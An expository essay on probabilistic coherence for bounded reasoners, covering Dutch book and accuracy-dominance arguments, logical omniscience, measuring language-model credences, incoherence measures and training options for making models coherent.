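# Should bounded AI reasoners be trained to be probabilistically coherent?

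## Credences, coherence and limited reasoners

People believe things more or less strongly. Someone may be fairly confident that a train will run on time and doubt that it will snow tomorrow. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number from 0, for certainty that a proposition is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. A set of credences is coherent when it obeys the axioms of probability, which means that a single probability distribution could assign all of them.

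Two classic arguments support coherence as a standard of rationality. One is that an agent who bets according to incoherent credences can lose money however things turn out. The other is that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth in every possible case. Both arguments depend on assuming unlimited reasoning power, which no person or AI system has. How coherent a limited reasoner should try to be was long a question mainly for philosophers. It became a practical question when large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, began to answer questions with probabilities, because developers can decide whether to train them to be coherent.

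### The axioms of probability

Given a list of possibilities of which exactly one holds, each proposition can be treated as the set of possibilities in which it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* gives three axioms for credences. No credence is negative. The proposition that covers every possibility has credence 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

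Suppose a person has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.4 that it will stay dry. Exactly one of these must happen, so the two credences have to add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1. A less obvious failure would be a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.65 in rain with wind. The credence in rain without wind would then have to be −0.05, and negative credences violate the probability axioms.

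The axioms allow very different credences. A person with 0.99 for rain and 0.01 for dry weather is as coherent as a person with the numbers reversed, whatever the sky looks like. The statistician Bruno de Finetti defended a weaker version of the requirement, under which a coherent agent doesn't need an opinion about everything. Its existing credences only have to be ones that can be extended to a full probability distribution without changing any of them. This version suits AI systems, since researchers can only question a model about a limited number of claims.

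### Coherence, calibration, accuracy and honesty

Coherence is easy to confuse with three other properties that people want from a forecaster. Accuracy is closeness to the truth. It is often measured by the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), summed or averaged over propositions, so lower is better. Calibration is agreement between credences and frequencies, so about 70% of the claims to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70% come true. Honesty is reporting one's own best estimate, whether or not it is correct. A perfectly accurate forecaster would also be calibrated, and would be coherent because the truth is coherent. For any two of the four properties, a forecaster who is not perfectly accurate can have one without the other.

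Suppose someone is certain that horse A will win a three-horse race. Their credences of 1, 0 and 0 are coherent, but if horse B wins, their summed Brier score is 2, the worst possible score for coherent credences in this race. A spectator who gave 0.1 to A, 0.9 to B and 0.1 to C would score 0.03, even though those credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.1.

Calibration does not guarantee coherence either. A forecaster who gives 50% to each of a hundred claims, half of which turn out true, is perfectly calibrated. But if the claims include "it will rain on Monday", "it will rain on Monday with wind" and "it will rain on Monday without wind", the forecaster is incoherent, because the credences in the last two should add up to the credence in the first.

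A miscalibrated forecaster can also be more accurate than a calibrated one. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. A colleague who says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one is miscalibrated, since it rains after every 90% forecast, but is far more useful and has a better Brier score of 0.01.

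An agent is honest when it reports what it actually thinks, so a report can be coherent, or even true, and still be dishonest. Suppose a car dealer privately gives an engine a 40% chance of lasting the year but tells a buyer that it is 90% likely to last and 10% likely to fail. The dealer's numbers are coherent because they add up to 100%, but they misrepresent what the dealer believes. The picnic planner who admits to 0.7 and 0.4 is honest despite being incoherent. Similarly, a witness who lies about a shop having been closed at noon may accidentally tell the truth because of a mistake about the time, and a sincere witness may report something false.

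The case of calibration without honesty matters most for AI. A person who secretly trusts an old almanac could be well calibrated by repeating the weather service's figures as their own opinion. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) quotes a warning by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a language model could likewise become calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual".

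### Logical omniscience and the Riemann hypothesis

Under the probability axioms, a coherent agent who has any credence in a logical truth must have credence 1, because a logical truth holds in every possibility. If one proposition follows from another, the agent must also be at least as confident in the conclusion as in the premise, however long the derivation. Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience.

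The Riemann hypothesis shows how demanding probabilistic coherence is. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and nobody has proved it in more than 150 years. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) describes most mathematicians as thinking it is probably true without ruling out that it is false. Computer searches have found no counterexample up to a height of about 3 trillion, and related statements have been proved, but Andrew Odlyzko, a leading expert on such computations, would not have been especially surprised by a very large counterexample.

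On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certifies that the statement and proof are correct. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the hypothesis followed from those axioms all along.

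A mathematician who in 2025 was certain of the mathematical axioms but gave the hypothesis 95% was incoherent, though hardly foolish. The hypothesis could not fail if the axioms held, so coherence required a credence of 1. A colleague who was 100% sure in 2025 would have satisfied the probability axioms on this point by luck, since no argument justified that certainty. Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, discusses a similar case in which one logic student gives an unfamiliar tautology 0.5 and another gives it 1, and many people will judge the first student to be the rational one.

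One defence of the axioms separates two senses of "ought". Credences may be something that ought to be coherent in the sense that there ought to be no war, which does not imply that a particular person ought to do something about it now. On this view, the mathematician fell short of an ideal but broke no rule that anyone could have followed in 2025. This defence preserves the ideal but leaves open how a limited reasoner should proceed, which a developer needs to know when choosing a training method.

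The example also shows that incoherence can be hard to detect. The mathematician presumably gave the negation of the hypothesis 5%, so anyone who checked only that 95% and 5% add up to 100% would have found nothing wrong. Exposing the incoherence took a proof that originally ran to 17 million lines.

### What makes a reasoner bounded

A bounded reasoner has limited time, memory and computation. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s for rationality that fits the information and computing capacity of real organisms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality*.

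The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* illustrates the limit on time with an offer of £100 for finding the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Almost nobody could do it, although the answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that nearly everybody is sure of. The chapter also illustrates the limit on memory. Fifty logically independent propositions can be true or false in about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, and an agent would have to store a credence for every one unless it made simplifying assumptions, such as that some propositions have no bearing on others. These assumptions are often false.

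Computation also takes time and money. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped develop the theory of subjective probability, pointed out in the 1960s that a person asked to bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. He suspected that any attempt to include this cost in the theory would end in paradox. AI systems calculate faster than people but face the same trade-off. When Rubinstein and colleagues checked a later, much shorter version of the Riemann proof, one of the checking programs took five hours.

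### Reading credences off a language model

Researchers need to find out what a language model's credences are before they can call it incoherent. Keeling and Street sort the methods for doing this into three groups and illustrate them with the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. If it answers "75%", the researcher records 0.75. Another method uses the probabilities the model computes as it generates text. Before producing each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so the researcher can ask whether the proposition is true or false and record the probability of the token "True". The last method is to ask the same question many times. If the model answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 separate trials, the researcher records 0.95. The precision depends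 on the number of trials. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) drew ten answers per question, so its frequencies could only be multiples of 0.1.

The confidence a model states may not match what it "believes". Keeling and Street point out that the stated number is a random draw from several the model could have produced. The model also learned to write by predicting human text, so a phrase such as "I'm 90% sure" may reflect how people talk more than any internal estimate. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that, on ten-option exam questions, models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the confidence in their own token probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time,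 whether or not they are right, although their internal signals help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

These were weak models, however, and strong ones do better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They tested whether a single hidden number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict held-back answers. For the most capable models, it ranked those answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time, and stated probabilities measured the hidden number relatively well. Both results were much weaker for less capable models. This is evidence that a strong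 model's stated probability tracks something that also guides its decisions, at least in such settings.

Ways of measuring a model's credences other than asking it also have problems. Token probabilities attach to strings of text, not propositions, and answer frequencies change with the user's sampling settings. Studies differ on which measure is best calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The result can depend on how researchers set up the comparison, even when the answers are identical. Keeling and Street think it plausible but unproven that language models have credences at all.

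None of the three readings is coherent by design. A model's next-token probabilities always add up to 1 for a given prompt, but this doesn't make its answers consistent across prompts. If it is asked in one conversation how likely it is to rain and in another how likely it is to stay dry, the two probabilities need not add up to 1.

### What "trained to be coherent" could mean

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.7 to rain and 0.4 to dry weather. A developer could respond in three quite different ways, and people might describe any of them as making the model coherent.

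One is to penalise the incoherence itself by adding a term to the training objective that grows with the violation, such as the square of the sum's excess over 1, which here is 0.01. More general penalties can be based on betting losses. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures incoherence by the profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) makes such losses a training objective and uses an adversary to search for violations, so nobody has to list them in advance. A coherence penalty can be computed without any information about the weather, so it does not distinguish good repairs from bad ones. It falls to zero at 0.65 and 0.35, and also at 0.05 and 0.95.

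Another approach is to train the model on a target that is already coherent. The target might be what actually happened (on a dry day, 0 for rain and 1 for dry) or a probability that someone has computed exactly, as for a card game. Matching such a target perfectly would make the model coherent as a by-product, but an imperfect match might not.

The developer could also leave the model unchanged and repair its answers afterwards, for instance by subtracting 0.05 from each number to get 0.65 and 0.35. This guarantees coherence among the claims it covers, but it is not training, since the model will keep producing the same mismatch.

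All three differ from the broader practice of consistency training, which rewards a model for giving matching outputs across related inputs or repeated samples. A model that always assigns 0.7 to rain and 0.4 to dry weather is consistent across samples but incoherent, because the two probabilities sum to more than 1.

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how far limited reasoners should pursue coherence. The philosopher Julia Staffel argues that they should come as close to it as they can, because even partial coherence brings some of the benefits. Others hold that when time and computation are limited, the rational credences to have can be incoherent. On a third view, a reasoner need only avoid the sure losses that an equally limited opponent could find and exploit. The most direct training proposal is to penalise incoherence wherever a developer can detect it. The main rival is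 to reward models for being right and expect coherence to follow as they improve.

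## The betting argument and the accuracy argument for coherence

One example shows how both classic arguments work. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in a proposition A and 0.6 in not-A, so the two add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

### A sure loss

The betting argument treats credences as prices. In Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent with credence 0.6 in A is equally willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise.

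The agent in the example will therefore buy a ticket on A and a ticket on not-A for $1.20 in total. Exactly one of them pays out, so the agent gets back $1 and loses 20 cents. The two tickets have a combined stake of $2, so the agent loses 10 cents per dollar staked. These two bets form a Dutch book, and the bookie can offer them without knowing anything about A. If the agent's credences were 0.4 and 0.4, the bookie would buy both tickets from the agent for 80 cents and collect $1.

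De Finetti proved that this holds generally. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states the theorem for any finite list of events: no Dutch book exists against an agent's credences if and only if some probability distribution could produce all of them.

The betting argument has to show both that incoherent agents are open to sure losses and that coherent agents are not. Hájek objects that many presentations prove only the first, so coherent agents may be open to sure losses too. He points out that everyone who breaks a given rule will eventually die, which is no reason to keep the rule, since everyone who keeps it will die too. Kemeny and Lehman independently closed this gap in 1955 by proving that no Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, exists against coherent credences.

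Hájek also noticed that the 0.6/0.6 agent is sure to gain if someone buys both tickets from it, because it takes in $1.20 and pays out $1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dutch Book Arguments* describes this "Czech Book" and Hájek's remedy, which is to assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. A coherent agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would then also sell both tickets at 60 cents each and make the same gain. Incoherence therefore exposes an agent to a sure loss that coherence avoids, without offering any sure gain that a coherent agent would miss.

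### How much a bettor can guarantee

Arbitrage profit measures how large the sure loss can be. Number the claims 1 to n and the logically possible cases 1 to m. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if claim i is true in case j and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢ be the agent's credence in claim i. A bettor chooses a stake bᵢ for each claim, positive to buy a ticket from the agent and negative to sell one. The arbitrage profit is the largest t that solves this problem:

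maximise t, subject to Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every case j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The first condition requires a profit of at least t in every case, and the second limits the total stake to 1. Using separate variables for purchases and sales makes every expression linear, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. In the 0.6/0.6 example, the bettor's best plan is to sell half a ticket each on A and not-A. This brings in 0.60 and pays out 0.50 whether or not A is true, for a profit of 0.10.

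The same number also measures distance from coherence. It equals the largest single change needed to reach the nearest coherent credences, where "nearest" means that this largest change is as small as possible. *Dutch Books for Language Models* proves this in a few lines:

1. Fix the bettor's stakes, b, and let π be any probability distribution over the cases. The bettor's expected profit under π is b·(Mπ − p), where Mπ lists the credences that π would produce. An average is never below its lowest item, and π may put all its weight on the worst case. The guaranteed profit is therefore the minimum of b·(Mπ − p) over all π.
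2. The bettor picks b to maximise that minimum. The expression is linear in b and linear in π, and both range over closed, bounded, convex sets. Under these conditions, the minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places.
3. Now fix π instead. The bettor does best by putting the whole stake on the claim with the largest gap between p and Mπ, and earns exactly that gap. The arbitrage profit is therefore the minimum, over all π, of the largest gap |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ|.

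This completes the proof, because the coherent credences are exactly those that some π produces. In the example, the nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, each 0.1 away from the original.

A language model's forecasts of a stock's next-day return show how the measure treats a less obvious violation. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between minus one standard deviation and zero, 0.3833 to a return between zero and plus one standard deviation, and 0.8167 to the combined range. The first two probabilities sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range, sell a third of a ticket on the combined range, and gain about 0.011 whatever the stock does. Raising the first two probabilities by about 0.011 each and lowering the third by the same amount would make them coherent.

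### What a sure loss shows

An incoherent agent loses nothing if it never meets a cunning bookie, or if it declines the bets, as real agents can. Hájek compares the mere possibility of a Dutch book to the possibility of dying painfully in Venice. Only people who go to Venice face that possibility, but it is hardly a reason to stay away.

Many defenders of the argument reply that the loss is only a symptom of inconsistency. Frank Ramsey, who introduced the betting argument in 1926, wrote that an agent who violated the laws of probability would choose differently depending on how the options were presented. Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt developed this into the view that incoherent agents value the same thing in two ways. A ticket on A and a ticket on not-A are together worth exactly a dollar whether or not A is true, but the 0.6/0.6 agent prices them at a total of $1.20.

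Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, argues that incoherence is a fault in the beliefs themselves. He says that a creature with no preferences would still be making a mistake if it thought P more likely than "P or Q". In his version of the betting argument, a credence of 0.6 justifies 60 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1, whether or not the agent ever bets. If an agent's credences justify prices that guarantee a loss, something is wrong with the credences.

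This answers the point about declining bets, but it still assumes that the values of separate bets add up, and they may not. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus could sensibly accept either of two $2 bets but refuse to take both. Christensen later restricted the argument to simple agents that care only about money and value every dollar equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the defect then lies in the combination of the credences and those preferences, so it doesn't follow that the same credences would be defective in every agent.

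The 0.6/0.6 agent raises a more basic problem. Sixty cents is a fair price for the ticket on A if the agent weighs the possible gain of 40 cents by 0.6 and the possible loss of 60 cents by 0.4. But its credence in not-A is also 0.6, and if it weighs the loss by that instead, it expects to lose 12 cents (0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60) and refuses the ticket. It would pay at most 50 cents for each ticket, and two tickets at that price cost exactly the dollar they return. Brian Hedden points out that the usual link between credences and prices assumes that the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, which is part of what the argument is supposed to prove.

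The betting argument therefore provides an exact test for incoherence and a natural way to measure it, but it is less successful at showing that every incoherent agent is irrational.

### A guaranteed gain in accuracy

Even if the betting argument worked, it would give an agent only a practical reason to be coherent. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), the philosopher James Joyce sought a reason based on how well beliefs fit the world. He started from a game that de Finetti and Savage had designed. A player receives a dollar for stating a number for each of several propositions, then pays back a penalty that depends on how far the numbers are from the truth. Under the averaged Brier score, a player who states 0.6 for a proposition and 0.2 for its negation pays 10 cents if the proposition is true and 50 cents if it is false. Stating 0.7 and 0.3 would have saved a cent either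 way. Joyce removed the money and treated the penalty as a measure of inaccuracy, which he thought any rational believer must want to reduce.

In the 0.6/0.6 case, one credence is 0.4 from the truth and the other is 0.6 from it, whether A is true or false. The summed Brier score is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5 it would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The second pair accuracy-dominates the first, meaning that it is more accurate whether A is true or false, and the agent can tell this without learning anything about A.

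The only coherent pairs that dominate the original 0.6 and 0.6 are those with a credence in A between about 0.49 and 0.51. Credences of 0.65 and 0.35 do not, because they would score 0.245 if A is true but 0.845 if A is false. An agent that becomes coherent by adopting a pair outside that range may end up less accurate than it was.

Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible world, provided that the measure of inaccuracy meets six conditions. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a related theorem for every continuous proper scoring rule, meaning a score on which a forecaster does best in expectation by reporting its actual credence. For any finite list of events, their theorem has two parts:

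- If a set of credences is incoherent, some coherent set has a strictly better total score in every possible case.
- If a set of credences is coherent, every other set has a worse total score in at least one case.

Like Kemeny and Lehman's result about bets, the second part shows that coherent agents don't face the criticism made of incoherent ones. In *Arguments For – Or Against – Probabilism?*, Hájek calls the structure of the two arguments "strikingly similar". The same credences are also acceptable under both. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) explains that de Finetti's two definitions of coherence, one through bets and the other through penalties, are equivalent.

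### Why the nearest coherent credences always win

For the Brier score, the theorem follows from the geometry of distance. An agent's credences in n claims form a point p in n-dimensional space. Each possible case is also a point, v, with a 1 for every true claim and a 0 for every false one. The summed Brier score of p in that case is ‖v − p‖², the squared distance between the points.

A set of credences is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of the points v, with the probabilities of the cases as weights. The coherent credences therefore form a convex set, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. For A and not-A, this set is the line segment between the two possible cases, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The credences (0.6, 0.6) are incoherent because they lie off that segment.

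Let p be incoherent, and let q be the coherent point closest to it. Take any case v. Since v and q both belong to the convex set, so does the point q + t(v − q) for any t between 0 and 1. That point cannot be closer to p than q is, so

‖q − p‖² ≤ ‖q − p‖² + 2t(q − p)·(v − q) + t²‖v − q‖².

Subtract ‖q − p‖² from both sides, divide by t and let t shrink towards 0. What remains is (q − p)·(v − q) ≥ 0, which means that the angle at q between p and v is at least a right angle. Expanding the squared distance from v to p then gives

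‖v − p‖² = ‖v − q‖² + ‖q − p‖² + 2(q − p)·(v − q) ≥ ‖v − q‖² + ‖q − p‖².

So q scores better than p in every case, by at least the squared distance between them. For the 0.6/0.6 agent, the squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which equals the improvement from 0.52 to 0.50.

The other half of the theorem concerns a coherent p, which is a weighted average of the points v. For any other point q, the average of ‖v − q‖² with the same weights exceeds the average of ‖v − p‖² by ‖p − q‖². So q must be less accurate than p in at least one case.

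The gain can be larger than the guaranteed minimum. Predd and colleagues consider credences of 0.95 in E and 0.55 in F, where E cannot be true unless F is. The nearest coherent credences are 0.75 and 0.75. Switching to them improves the summed score by 0.08 if E and F are both true or both false, and by 0.48 if only F is true.

For other proper scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a more general measure called a Bregman divergence, and the proof has the same structure.

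### The total improves, but individual credences may not

Accuracy dominance guarantees an improvement only in the total score. Suppose A is true and an agent has credences of 0.9 in A and 0.3 in not-A. Moving to the nearest coherent credences, 0.8 and 0.2, lowers the summed Brier score from 0.10 to 0.08. The improvement comes entirely from not-A. The contribution from A rises from 0.01 to 0.04, so someone who asked only about A would get a less accurate answer than before.

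Giving A more weight reduces this harm. If the credence in A counts nine times as much as the credence in not-A, the nearest coherent pair is 0.88 and 0.12. The theorem still holds with fixed weights like these, but Ben Levinstein has shown that the argument can fail if the importance of a claim depends on how the world turns out.

The repair can also discard good evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* discusses an example from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson. An agent knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. The sensible repair is to keep the 0.7 and lower the 0.6 to 0.3. But if the coin lands tails, the repaired credences receive a Brier penalty of 0.98, while the original ones receive only 0.65. Every pair that dominates the original on the Brier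 score changes the credence in heads, which the agent had good reason to hold. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew have defended the accuracy argument against this objection. Even if they are right that the agent should be coherent, the example shows that accuracy dominance alone cannot identify the best repair.

### The choice of score

The accuracy argument depends on the measure of accuracy. A natural alternative to the Brier score adds the gaps between each credence and the truth without squaring them. On that measure, credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A score 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and credences of 0.5 in each also score 1. No coherent pair dominates the incoherent pair, since any coherent pair that does better when A is true does worse when A is false.

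The usual reason for rejecting the plain gap is that it is not proper, meaning that a forecaster can lower their expected penalty by reporting something other than their actual credence. Predd and colleagues give the example of a forecaster with a credence of 0.6, who expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but 0.47 for reporting 0.65. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap, reporting 0.65 instead of 0.6 would raise the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425.

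Joyce's 1998 paper relies on different conditions. One of them, Weak Convexity, requires that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is more accurate than either. This rules out measuring inaccuracy by the plain gap between credence and truth. Maher replies in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of the six conditions are implausible and that the argument fails without them. Joyce later argued for proper scores more directly. If a score were not proper, someone with certain coherent credences would expect a rival set to be at least as accurate, so those coherent credences could never be the only rational response to the evidence. But Joyce claimed that for any coherent credences, some evidence makes them the only rational response. Hájek has criticised this argument too, and Pettigrew has defended it.

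People who accept only proper scores may still disagree about which coherent credences should replace incoherent ones. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.99 in A and 0.3 in not-A. Under the Brier score, the nearest coherent pair is 0.845 and 0.155. Under the logarithmic score, which is also proper but punishes confident errors much more severely, it is about 0.94 and 0.06. If A is false, the logarithmic pair has a Brier score of 1.76, worse than the original pair's 1.47. Aaron Bronfman objects that if each acceptable score recommends a different replacement, and each replacement risks doing worse than the original on the other scores, an agent might reasonably keep its incoherent credences. This objection no longer applies once an agent or a developer has settled on one score, but the theorem doesn't determine which score to choose.

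The accuracy argument also assumes that the list of claims stays fixed. Jennifer Carr began the study of what happens when it doesn't. An agent with credences of 0.5 in A and in not-A could halve its summed Brier score by having no opinion about not-A. Averaging the score instead of summing it removes this incentive but creates another, since the agent could then get a perfect score by being certain of one obvious tautology and having no other opinions.

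The other assumption is that credences do not influence the facts. Imagine a mind reader who controls whether A is true. If an agent's credences are exactly 0.8 in A and 0.1 in not-A, the mind reader makes A true. Otherwise, the mind reader makes A false if the agent's credence in A is above 0.5, and true if it is 0.5 or below. The incoherent pair, 0.8 and 0.1, is then the most accurate one available. Joyce and Pettigrew accept this conclusion and limit the argument to cases where the agent's credences do not affect the outcome.

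### What both arguments assume about the agent

Both arguments start from a complete list of the logically possible cases, which is used to fill in M in the linear program and to define the coherent set in the projection proof. The list is trivial for A and not-A, but for other claims, writing it down may require a proof that nobody has found.

In 2025 the mathematician gave the Riemann hypothesis a credence of 0.95 and its negation 0.05. The proof released in November 2026 showed that the hypothesis follows from the axioms, so it is true in every possible case in which they hold, and credences of 1 and 0 dominate the mathematician's. But in 2025 the mathematician had no way of knowing which cases to rule out. When both truth and falsity are counted as possible, credences of 0.95 and 0.05 are coherent, and no others dominate them.

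Hájek says that the betting argument concerns an ideal of rationality for logically omniscient agents, not for humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how poorly this ideal can suit other agents. Suppose an agent knows that a sentence is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood but doesn't know which. Any credence between 0 and 1 exposes it to a sure loss, which it can avoid only by guessing correctly whether to assign 0 or 1. A credence of 0.5 seems more reasonable than a guess. The agent cannot always work out the answer, because no mechanical procedure can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth.

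The accuracy theorem guarantees that dominating credences exist, but it doesn't account for the work of finding them. Even an agent that knew all the relevant logic would have to do that work. Andrews notes that the time needed to solve the linear program grows only polynomially with the number of claims and cases. But each additional independent claim doubles the number of cases, so the program soon becomes too large to solve. For the 0.6/0.6 agent, the guaranteed gain is at most 0.02 in summed Brier score, and a bounded reasoner might improve its accuracy more by using the same effort to find out whether A is true.

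## The view that limited reasoners should come as close to coherence as they can

In *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, Zynda (1996) defends the probability axioms by arguing that an ideal nobody can reach still matters if there is a clear sense in which some thinkers come closer to it than others. Similarly, no machinist has ever turned a perfect cylinder, but the specification still makes some parts better than others and gives the workshop a reason to buy a better lathe.

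The view also requires that coming closer to coherence be worth something even if the reasoner never fully reaches it. The runner-up for a dream job gets nothing, whereas someone who half-learns a language can already use it. Julia Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) argues that approaching coherence is like learning a language in this respect. In Jackson's summary, Staffel holds that credences serve to represent the world and to guide action, and that more coherent credences can do both better. To defend this, Staffel needs a measure of incoherence and a proof that reducing it brings benefits before the agent is fully coherent.

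### Measuring degrees of incoherence

Zynda's measure depends on which parts of an agent's credences are coherent. Staffel objects that it ignores the size of the errors. Someone with hundreds of credences, each wrong by a thousandth, might have few coherent parts and still be very close to coherence. Zynda had noticed this and thought both ways of comparing agents deserved study.

The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane measure incoherence by the loss that a bettor can guarantee the agent will suffer. Doubling every bet doubles the loss, so they divide it by the size of the bets. Dividing by the total stake gives the arbitrage profit, which is 0.10 for the 0.6/0.6 agent, and dividing by the largest single stake gives 0.20. Both figures are distances from coherence. The arbitrage profit is the largest change that any single credence needs, while the second figure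 is the sum of the changes.

These measures can give different answers about who is more incoherent. Suppose two forecasters each give the chances of rain and of dry weather in four cities. Rosa gives 0.6 to both rain and dry weather in Paris but is coherent about the other three cities. Karl gives 0.57 to both in every city.

| Measure of incoherence | Rosa | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed loss ÷ total stake (largest single change) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
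| Guaranteed loss ÷ largest stake (sum of changes) | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Squared distance to the nearest coherent credences | 0.020 | 0.039 |

Karl is more inconsistent overall, although Rosa has the worst single inconsistency. If Rosa said 0.6 and 0.6 for all four cities, her arbitrage profit would still be 0.10, because the extra bets would increase the loss and the total stake in the same proportion. Staffel calls this the swamping problem and prefers to divide the loss by the largest stake. Her approach seems right for judging a reasoner as a whole, although the arbitrage profit is better for finding its most exploitable error.

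De Bona and Staffel use a family of incoherence measures based on proper scoring rules. For a score S, let d(c, y) be the extra penalty that an agent with coherent credences y would expect if it adopted c instead. The incoherence of c is the smallest value of d(c, y) over all coherent y. With the Brier score, this is the squared distance in the last row of the table.

The choice of score can also change which credences count as more incoherent. On the Brier score, credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation are about five times as incoherent as credences of 0.99 and 0.1 (0.020 against 0.004). On the logarithmic score, the second pair is more incoherent (0.050 against 0.041), because that score gives more weight to small differences near 0 and 1. A developer who penalises incoherence therefore has to decide which kind matters most.

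### A route that improves accuracy and reduces betting losses

De Bona and Staffel proved in 2017 that an incoherent agent can gain accuracy without becoming fully coherent. Let c be its credences and c* the nearest coherent ones. The agent moves a fraction λ of the way along the straight line between them, to

c_λ = (1 − λ)c + λc*.

The theorem says that c_λ is both less incoherent than c and more accurate in every possible case. It applies to proper scores that are continuous, that add up penalties claim by claim, and that are convex, which means that the penalty at a point between two sets of credences is never more than the corresponding weighted average of their penalties. For any case w, convexity gives

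S(c_λ, w) ≤ (1 − λ)S(c, w) + λS(c*, w) < S(c, w).

The last step holds because c* is more accurate than c in every case, as the proof of the accuracy theorem shows. Convexity also implies that d(c_λ, c*) is at most (1 − λ)d(c, c*), so incoherence falls by at least a fraction λ.

On the Brier score, a reasoner that cannot become fully coherent can still get most of the guaranteed gain by moving halfway. If the 0.6/0.6 agent moves to 0.55/0.55, halfway to 0.5/0.5, its penalty falls from 0.52 to 0.505, which is three quarters of the gain from moving all the way.

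In 2018 De Bona and Staffel showed that an agent can reduce its betting losses at the same time. The agent's guaranteed loss, divided by either the total stake or the largest stake, is a distance from its credences to the convex set of coherent credences. Moving a fraction λ of the way towards any point in that set therefore reduces the loss by at least that fraction, so an agent that moves straight towards c* gets both benefits.

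### Why the route matters

Improving accuracy takes more than becoming coherent. The agent with credence 0.6 in both A and not-A could become perfectly coherent by moving to 0.95 in A and 0.05 in not-A, but if A is false, its Brier score would worsen from 0.52 to 1.805.

| Credences in A and not-A | Arbitrage profit | Brier score if A is true | Brier score if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 (start) | 0.10 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
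| 0.55, 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.775, 0.325 | 0.05 | 0.156 | 1.056 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0 | 0.005 | 1.805 |

The pairs in the second and third rows are each halfway to a coherent pair. They are equally incoherent, but only 0.55/0.55 is sure to be an improvement. Moving to 0.95/0.05 lowers the expected penalty only if the probability of A is above about 71%. An agent with evidence for such a high probability might be right to make that move, but because of the evidence rather than because 0.95/0.05 is coherent.

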